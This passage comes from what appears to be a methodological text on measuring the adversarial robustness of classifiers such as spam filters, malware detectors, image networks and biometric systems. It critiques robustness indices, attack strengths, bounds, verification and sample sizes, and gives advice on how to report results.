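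For this reason, several researchers want the whole curve to be the main result. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed it as a replacement for single-strength measures, and Scionis and colleagues argue that it should guide robustness evaluations. The curve removes the need to choose a single strength, but it still depends on the distance. The curves of two classifiers may cross under one distance and not under another. Göpfert also studied when a change of norm alters the shape of the curves.

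If the curves cross, the designer's choice depends on how strong the attackers are likely to be. Suppose that some spammers stop at three changes and the rest at five. A catches 70 per cent of the spam from both groups, while B catches all the spam from the first group and none from the second. B is better if more than 70 per cent of the spam comes from the first group. An estimate of that share may be uncertain, but it can be checked. Summing results over the tested strengths also involves a weighting, because it treats every strength as equally important, usually without a reason.

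### The Robustness Index

A recent measure averages the curve in just this way. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, define the Robustness Index as

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to ε_max,

where Acc(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of strength ε. It is the average accuracy over the tested range. By the area identity, under an optimal attack it also equals the mean of the smaller of d_min and ε_max, divided by ε_max. Here d_min is the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about a sample, and it is zero for samples it already gets wrong.

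Applied to the malicious samples of the example, with the distance treated as a real number, the index depends on ε_max as follows.

| ε_max | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The two classifiers have the same index at an ε_max of about 4.86, so when a designer reports only the index, the choice of ε_max determines which classifier looks better.

Rajhans and Khawarey approximate the index by a straight line:

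RI ≈ Acc(0) + ½ ε_max Acc′(0),

where Acc′(0) is the slope of the accuracy curve at zero, normally negative. This shows that the index mixes accuracy without an attack and the rate at which accuracy falls. But the approximation fails for classifiers that hold out for a while and then collapse. B's slope at zero is zero, so the formula gives an index of 1 for every ε_max, even though B catches nothing from strength 4 upwards.

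The scores are hard to interpret because they mix ordinary errors with the loss under attack. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked two small neural networks with FGSM, which moves every feature by ε in a single step. A phishing detector with a clean accuracy of 0.91 scored 0.615. A network intrusion detector scored higher, at 0.692, despite a clean accuracy of only 0.74, because its accuracy fell less. Dividing each score by the clean accuracy separates the loss under attack from the ordinary errors, and gives 0.68 for the phishing detector and 0.94 for the intrusion detector.

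The index cannot exceed the clean accuracy unless the attack improves the classifier, so comparing the two is a quick check on published figures. Rajhans and Khawarey report a clean accuracy of 0.73 for the intrusion detector trained on attacked samples, but indices of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or the attacks corrected errors instead of causing them.

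Both studies that use the index run attacks on samples from both classes. For an evasion test, the designer should replace the accuracy in the average with the share of malicious samples that the classifier detects, for the same reason that applies to the success rate η.

The spacing of the strengths also limits how small a difference the index can show. Rajhans and Khawarey measured accuracy at ten evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 0.30 and joined the points with straight lines. If accuracy never rises as strength increases, the index can be off by up to one eighteenth of the total fall in accuracy. For a fall of 0.9, that is 0.05, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two classifiers may not be real.

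### A flat curve may come from the attack

Rajhans and Khawarey also found that PGD did less damage than FGSM, although it takes several steps and should be stronger. At ε = 0.30, the phishing detector's accuracy was 0.30 under FGSM but about 0.72 under PGD. Much of this difference comes from PGD's settings. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move no feature by more than 0.10 in total, even though six of the ten tested strengths allowed more. The PGD curve above ε = 0.10 therefore gives little information about the classifier.

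The follow-up study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tried larger steps. For the intrusion detector, the index under PGD fell from 0.761 with steps of 0.01 to 0.679 with steps of 0.05, below the 0.713 for FGSM. The study attributes the higher index with small steps to the clipping of each step to the limit, but it counts ten steps of 0.01 as 0.30. They add up to only 0.10, and that shortfall is a simpler explanation.

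The follow-up keeps ε_max at 0.30 and notes that indices are comparable only at the same ε_max. It argues that a wider range would hardly change the ranking, since accuracy under its strongest attack has mostly levelled off by 0.30. This follows only if the classifier with the higher index also has the higher accuracy where the curves level off. In the example, A's curve is level from strength 2 to just below 6, and A overtakes B in that range. If both accuracies have fallen to zero, the ranking cannot change, because increasing ε_max further shrinks both indices by the same factor.

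The choice of attack affected the ranking more visibly. The follow-up compares random forests with XGBoost, a widely used method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the previous ones. It attacks both with ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes in the score; Square Attack, a random search guided by the score; and HopSkipJump.

| Data | Attack | Random forest: RI | XGBoost: RI |
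|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | ZOO | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| Phishing | Square Attack | 0.793 | 0.362 |
| Phishing | HopSkipJump | 0.805 | 0.653 |
| Network intrusion | ZOO | 0.806 | 0.886 |
| Network intrusion | Square Attack | 0.184 | 0.299 |
| Network intrusion | HopSkipJump | 0.844 | 0.806 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost has the higher index under ZOO and by far the lower one under Square Attack. Its index of 0.980 under ZOO is almost the same as its clean accuracy of 0.981, so the curve is nearly flat. ZOO fails because the trees have no usable gradient. On the intrusion data, the random forest has the higher index under HopSkipJump and the lower one under Square Attack.

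*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends reporting the index under the strongest available attack. On that basis, the random forest is more robust on the phishing data and XGBoost on the intrusion data. The designer can do better by combining the attacks sample by sample, as Siedel and colleagues did, and counting a sample as caught only if every attack fails on it. The combined curve can't lie above the curve of any single attack on the same samples, and it may lie well below all of them if the attacks succeed on different samples.

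## What the results allow the designer to claim

A robustness curve consists of error rates measured under particular conditions, and the designer's claim has to include those conditions. Suppose the designer in the spam example tests the linear filter on 2,000 spam emails from the final test set. At d_MAX = 9, the filter misses 1,060 of them. These counts are invented, like the earlier ones. A complete claim would be:

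"The filter missed 53 per cent of the spam in this test set when an attacker who knew every weight hid or inserted up to nine words in each email, choosing the words that lowered the score most. The filter's threshold flags 1 per cent of legitimate validation emails."

In symbols, for m malicious test samples x_1, …, x_m, the measured rate is

FN = (1/m) Σ 1[g(A(x_i)) < 0], where d(x_i, A(x_i)) ≤ d_MAX for every i.

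The bracket equals 1 if the modified sample passes and 0 if the classifier catches it. The samples x_i are the data, and g is one trained classifier with one threshold. The attack function A depends on what the attacker knows and can modify, and on how well the program searches. The rate may change if any of these do.

Shorter versions of the claim are usually false.

| Condition left out | Shortened claim | Why it is false |
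|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The filter misses 53 per cent of attacked spam | A lower FN rate is always available to a designer who accepts more false positives |
| Data | The filter misses 53 per cent under this attack, whatever the mailbox | Spam from another year or in another language may be easier or harder to disguise |
| Share of spam modified | The filter misses 53 per cent of spam | If spammers modify only a fifth of their emails and the filter misses 5 per cent of the rest, it misses 14.6 per cent |
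| Attack function | Changing nine words gets 53 per cent of spam through | Nine badly chosen words get far fewer emails through |
| Knowledge | A spammer who can change nine words succeeds half the time | A spammer who doesn't know the weights may need many more changes |
| Distance | Small changes get 53 per cent of spam through | Moving the text into an image may look like a small change, but the test did not include it |
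| Strength | The filter stops 47 per cent of attacks | At 22 words, it stops only about a tenth |

These omissions mislead in different directions. Omitting that the simulated attacker has perfect knowledge makes the filter look worse than it would be against most spammers, while omitting the attack strength hides how much worse the filter gets beyond nine words.

### Lower and upper bounds on the damage

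Designers usually want to know the worst-case damage, which is the share of malicious samples that some real modification within the limit would get past the classifier. The measured rate can be too low if the search misses evasions that exist, or too high if the simulation allows changes that no attacker could make to a real object.

The following counts are invented. Out of 100 malware samples, real modifications within the limit could get exactly 40 past a detector.

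| Search | Permitted changes | Samples that evade | What the count gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All real ones, no others | 40 | The true number |
| Heuristic | Real ones only | 28 | A lower bound |
| Exact | All real ones and some impossible ones | 65 | An upper bound |
| Heuristic, few steps | All real ones and some impossible ones | 33 | Neither |
| Heuristic, many steps | All real ones and some impossible ones | 52 | Neither |

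A designer who doesn't know the true number can't tell whether 33 or 52 is too low or too high, because the two errors partly cancel. Most published tests that run a gradient attack on feature vectors have this problem. The designer can get a lower bound by building the modified programs and running them. If 21 of the 52 still work and still evade, the true number is at least 21. The upper bound of 65 holds only if the permitted changes include every change a real attacker could make.

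With the counts of 28 and 65, the designer can report that between 28 and 65 per cent of these samples could evade detection. This interval may be enough to choose between detectors. Another detector with an interval of 10 to 25 per cent on the same samples is certainly better, but one with an interval of 20 to 50 per cent might not be.

Comparing two classifiers by their lower bounds alone is risky, because an attack may come close to the worst case on one and fall far short of it on the other. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier on top, at a fixed ℓ2 limit of 0.25. The "budget" in the title is the number of attack steps, not d_MAX. For ViT-B/16, 60.1 per cent of correctly classified images survived 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4 per cent survived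 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the same increase in steps lowered survival by only 2.0 percentage points.

The survival rate after 10 steps gave no warning of this. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, so a designer can't correct for a weak attack by subtracting a standard margin. Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the same 10-step attack. They compared three drops in the score g for each image:

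- L, the largest drop that a straight-line approximation of g predicts within the limit, which is d_MAX times the dual norm of the gradient
- D_1, the actual drop after a single step of full length
- D_10, the largest drop that the single step or the 10-step attack achieved

The drift is (D_10 − D_1)/L. If L = 2, D_1 = 1.2 and D_10 = 2.8, the drift is 0.8. A large drift means the attack gained a lot by following the curvature of g, so more steps may gain more. A network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss.

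Choosing networks by drift helps a designer who can run only a few thorough tests. The 200-step attacks took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about two for the 10-step attacks. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points. Choosing the 11 networks with the largest drift found 11 of these 17, while choosing 11 by survival rate found only five, about as many as a random choice would. The 200-step attacks did not reach the worst case. In a check on five networks, 500-step attacks succeeded on a further 27.9 per cent of the surviving images in the most vulnerable group.

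### What a proof adds

A verification method is meant to prove that no change within the declared distance lets a particular sample evade the classifier. For a linear classifier with real-valued features, the formula for the minimum evasion distance already provides this proof, because a sample the classifier catches is safe if this distance is at least d_MAX.

For a neural network, the method computes a lower bound on the score over all permitted inputs. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden units:

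h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2), h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2), g = h_1 − h_2 − 0.25.

The malicious sample (0.6, 0.3) has a score of g = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.35. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, then x_1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x_2 between 0.2 and 0.4. Then h_1 is at least 0.7 and h_2 at most 0.5, so g is at least 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.05. Because this bound is below zero, it does not rule out evasion.

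No evading sample exists, however, because g equals 2x_2 − 0.25 over this range and never falls below 0.15. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h_1, which occurs only at x_1 = 0.5, with the largest h_2, which occurs only at x_1 = 0.7. Splitting the range of x_1 at 0.6 and repeating the calculation gives a bound of 0.05 on each half, which completes the proof.

More splits give tighter bounds, but the number of pieces can double with every split, so exact verification suits small networks better than large ones. For tree ensembles, exact solvers are already practical in some experiments, such as those in which Gerlach and colleagues chose their attack strengths in 2025. When a method runs out of time, it leaves some samples undecided. Suppose an attack gets 310 of 1,000 malicious samples past a classifier, and a verifier proves that 520 others are safe. The remaining 170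 are undecided, so the worst-case FN rate on this test set is between 31 and 48 per cent.

A proof covers every change within the declared distance, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. It removes the doubt about whether the search missed a successful attack, which matters most for networks whose gradients mislead an attack. It also stays valid when some of the declared changes are impossible.

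The proof does not show that the distance describes the attacker. A proof for nine changed words does not apply to a spammer who sends the text as an image. The digit network that Tramèr and colleagues examined also had a valid proof, but it covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another. A proof also covers only the emails tested, so the share of samples with a proof is an estimate, like any other error rate measured on a sample.

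### How much the number of samples matters

Suppose the designer tests 300 malicious samples and none of them evades. If the true FN rate under this attack is p, the chance of seeing no evasion among 300 independent samples is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If none of n attack samples evades the classifier, the upper limit on the false negative (FN) rate is roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A test with no evasions among 300 samples is therefore compatible with an FN rate of up to about 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, the designer needs about 3,000 samples with no evasions.

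When some samples do evade, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

FN ± 1.96 √(FN (1 − FN)/m).

For the 53 per cent among 2,000 emails, this gives 53 ± 2.2, or about 51 to 55 per cent. The interval describes uncertainty about other emails from the same source under the same attack. It does not account for evasions that a heuristic attack missed, and testing more emails does not make the attack better at finding them.

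The samples are often not independent. Spam arrives in campaigns, and the emails of one campaign may differ only in a name or a link. If the 300 emails come from 20 campaigns and all emails in a campaign get the same result, the designer in effect has 20 samples, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. Biometric data have a similar problem. The face and fingerprint scores that Biggio and colleagues used in 2014 include 266,772 impostor comparisons, but these come from comparing only 517 people with one another. The designer should therefore count campaigns, malware families or people, and resample whole groups to estimate the uncertainty.

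Two classifiers tested on the same emails need a paired comparison. Suppose that under attack, filter 1 misses 60 emails that filter 2 catches, and filter 2 misses 40 that filter 1 catches. The difference is 20 emails out of 2,000, or 1 percentage point. Emails on which both filters agree do not affect it, and its standard error is about √(60 + 40)/2,000, or 0.5 points. Filter 2 is probably better, but the difference is only about two standard errors. Separate confidence intervals for the two filters, each about 2 points either side of the estimate, would have overlapped and hidden this difference.

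### Results at other strengths

The worst-case FN rate never falls as the attack strength d_MAX grows, so an upper bound on the damage at one strength also holds at every lower strength, but may not hold at higher ones.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) illustrates how sharply a classifier can fail just beyond the tested range. Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST (28-by-28-pixel images of clothing) in three ways: on unmodified images only, or with additional images attacked at an ℓ∞ strength of 0.1 or 0.2 of the brightness range. He then attacked all 10,000 test images with 20 steps of PGD from three random starting points and kept the worst result for each image.

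| Attack strength in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The networks trained on images attacked at strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 are almost equally accurate against attacks of strength 0.1, but at 0.2 the accuracy of the first collapses. Durgule concludes that robustness does not carry over from one strength to another, but his figures support this only for attacks stronger than those used in training. The network trained at 0.2 did slightly better at 0.1 than the one trained for that strength, though it lost 1.6 points of accuracy on unmodified images. The experiment used one small architecture and one dataset, and the table does not give the spread over the three training runs.

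Durgule also recorded the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is, during attacks of strength 0.1. The average final loss was similar for the two networks (0.388 and 0.440), and so were their accuracies at that strength. At strength 0.2, however, their accuracies differ by 60 points. Durgule takes the similar losses, despite this gap, as evidence that the loss is a poor guide to robustness. I read them instead as another sign that measurements at one strength can miss a failure at the next.

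### Results under other distances

Simple inequalities determine how much a proof for one distance implies about another. For n features,

||δ||_∞ ≤ ||δ||_2 ≤ √n ||δ||_∞.

A proof for all ℓ∞ changes up to 0.1 also covers all ℓ2 changes up to 0.1. For images with n pixels, an ℓ2 proof would need a limit of 0.1 × √n to cover all ℓ∞ changes up to 0.1. With 784 pixels, that limit is 2.8. If the ℓ2 limit is between 0.1 and 2.8, a proof in one distance only partly covers the changes allowed by the other, so the designer has to test both.

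A classifier can even pass one test and fail the other. Of the two linear classifiers compared earlier, B was twice as robust as A in ℓ1 but half as robust in ℓ∞. With an ℓ1 limit of 1.5, only B detects the sample, and with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.8, only A does.

If an attacker could use either kind of change, the designer should count a sample as caught only when it withstands both attacks. The share of such samples can't be calculated from the separate results. If 80 per cent of samples withstand the ℓ1 attack and 75 per cent the ℓ∞ attack, between 55 and 75 per cent withstand both. Once both attacks have run on the same samples, the designer can report the exact share without running any more. This share doesn't cover an attacker who mixes the two kinds of change in one sample.

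The designer can also train a classifier to resist unforeseen attacks. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat training as a game in which the designer and the attacker each choose a probability distribution over their options. The classifier's weights are drawn at random, so the attacker can't target one set of weights and has to make more changes for the same expected success. In tests on digits, spam and PDF malware, they report a better balance of detections and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, including under attacks other than the one assumed in training. The FN rate of such a classifier is an average over the random weights, and the designer's claim also requires that the attacker does not learn which weights are in use.

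### A simulated attack compared with real ones

Biometrics offers a rare chance to compare a simulated attack with the real one. In a face and fingerprint system, each matcher gives a score for how closely the submitted face or finger resembles the stored one. In a 2014 test of such a system, Biggio and colleagues simulated perfect fakes by changing these scores, without making physical copies. For a fake fingerprint, they replaced the impostor's fingerprint score with a genuine client's and left the face score unchanged. They warned that assuming a perfect copy might be too pessimistic.

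In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) had already begun to check the perfect-copy assumption against real fakes. They confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system that checks two, but also found that the assumption can be too pessimistic. Akhtar (2012) reported in his thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, that the assumption's accuracy depends on the trait, the matching algorithm and how the attacker makes the fake. He summarised the quality of a fake in a single parameter, which he also called attack strength. This gives biometric tests the graded scale that a list of faked traits lacks.

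Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, developed the idea further. They model the score of a fake as a mixture of a genuine score S_G and an ordinary impostor's score S_I:

S_F = α S_G + (1 − α) S_I.

The number α varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one attempt to the next. If it is always 1, the fakes score like the real trait, as assumed in 2014. If it is always 0, they are useless. Its average follows from the average scores:

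mean α = (mean fake − mean impostor) / (mean genuine − mean impostor).

If impostors score 0.1 on average, genuine clients 0.7 and fakes 0.3, the mean α is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1), or about 0.33. Biggio and colleagues fitted the model to several collections of actual fake samples.

| Real fakes | Mean α |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints in silicone (2009 collection) or alginate | 0.08 |
| Fingerprints in gelatin | 0.23 |
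| Fingerprints in silicone (2011 collection) or latex | 0.40 |
| Faces: personal photos, or 3D masks | 0.38 |
| Faces: photos taken with the client's help (Print Attack collection) | 0.78 |
| Faces: photos taken with the client's help (Photo Attack collection) | 0.91 |

The assumption was nearly right for the best face photos but far off for every kind of fake fingerprint, even though the clients had helped to make them. The more alarming 2014 result, a success rate of about 70 per cent for fake fingerprints, therefore had the weaker basis. Nobody can correct it afterwards, because the score collection contains no fakes. Silicone appears in both the weakest and the strongest group of fake fingerprints, so naming the material is not enough to describe the attack.

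Biggio and colleagues then tested their model on two newer collections of fakes that they had not used to build it. They compared ten rules for combining the face and fingerprint scores, with thresholds that reject 2 per cent of genuine clients. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four of these rules. The simulated attacks use the strongest group of known fakes for each trait (mean α of 0.40 for fingerprints and 0.91 for faces) rather than the perfect copies of 2014.

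| Combination rule | Fingerprint, simulated | Fingerprint, real | Face, simulated | Face, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 41.8 | 37.8 | 51.8 | 3.1 |
| Likelihood ratio designed for perfect copies | 47.4 | 49.8 | 55.1 | 4.0 |
| Product of the scores | 30.6 | 23.4 | 37.9 | 4.9 |
| SVM trained on simulated strong fakes | 25.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 19.1 |

The simulation was roughly right for fingerprints and usually far too pessimistic for faces. The perfect-copy assumption had fitted faces best in one collection, but it fitted the new face fakes badly, as their mean α was only 0.33. In the second row, the real fingerprints did slightly better than the simulated ones, so the simulation was not a reliable upper bound. The results also vary widely. The 37.8 per cent in the first row had a standard deviation of 21.6 points over 25 runs.

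A designer cannot assume that planning for a pessimistic attack adds a margin of safety. The rule designed for perfect copies accepted more real fakes of both kinds than the ordinary likelihood ratio did, though the differences are well within the variation between runs. Simulation was more useful for ranking the rules than for estimating their error rates. Biggio and colleagues combined the results into one error rate, with half the weight on ordinary impostors and a quarter on each kind of fake. The simulated rates were 1.5 to 2.4 times as high as the real ones, but the simulated and real rankings of the ten rules had a correlation of about 0.89. The rule that came first in the simulation came third against the real fakes.

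To allow for unknown fakes, they also varied α over its whole range and plotted the resulting band of error rates. The curves for the new fakes almost always fell inside it. This is weaker support than it seems, because the band covers everything from useless fakes to nearly perfect ones, so it would contain most results.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge or repeat a test:

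- *Classifier:* the training data, the threshold and the FP rate at that threshold
- *Test data:* their source and dates, and the number of independent groups as well as samples
- *Attacker:* the goal, the five items of knowledge and the share of malicious samples modified
- *Permitted changes:* the rules in the code, and whether anyone built and tested the modified objects
- *Distance:* the formula, the scaling and the limits in original units
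- *Strengths:* every tested value of d_MAX, including zero, and the reason for the highest
- *Attack function:* the algorithm, its settings, and whether it is exact or heuristic
- *Results:* the rate at every strength with its sampling uncertainty, and whether it is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither
- *Exclusions:* known attacks that the test leaves out

For the linear spam filter, a weak wording of the result would be: "The filter is 47 per cent robust to adversarial attacks."

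A sound wording of the same result would be: "We tested the filter on 2,000 spam emails that arrived after the training period, at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of legitimate validation emails. With no attack, it missed 5 per cent of the spam. It missed 53 per cent (95 per cent interval 51 to 55, if the emails are independent) when a simulated spammer who knew all the filter's weights hid or inserted up to nine words in every email. The attack is optimal for this filter, so spammers who know less can't do better on these emails within the same limit. We did not test text in images or a filter retrained on modified spam."

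The attack on the random forest in the same comparison is heuristic, so the designer should write "at least" before the percentage and drop the sentence about optimality.
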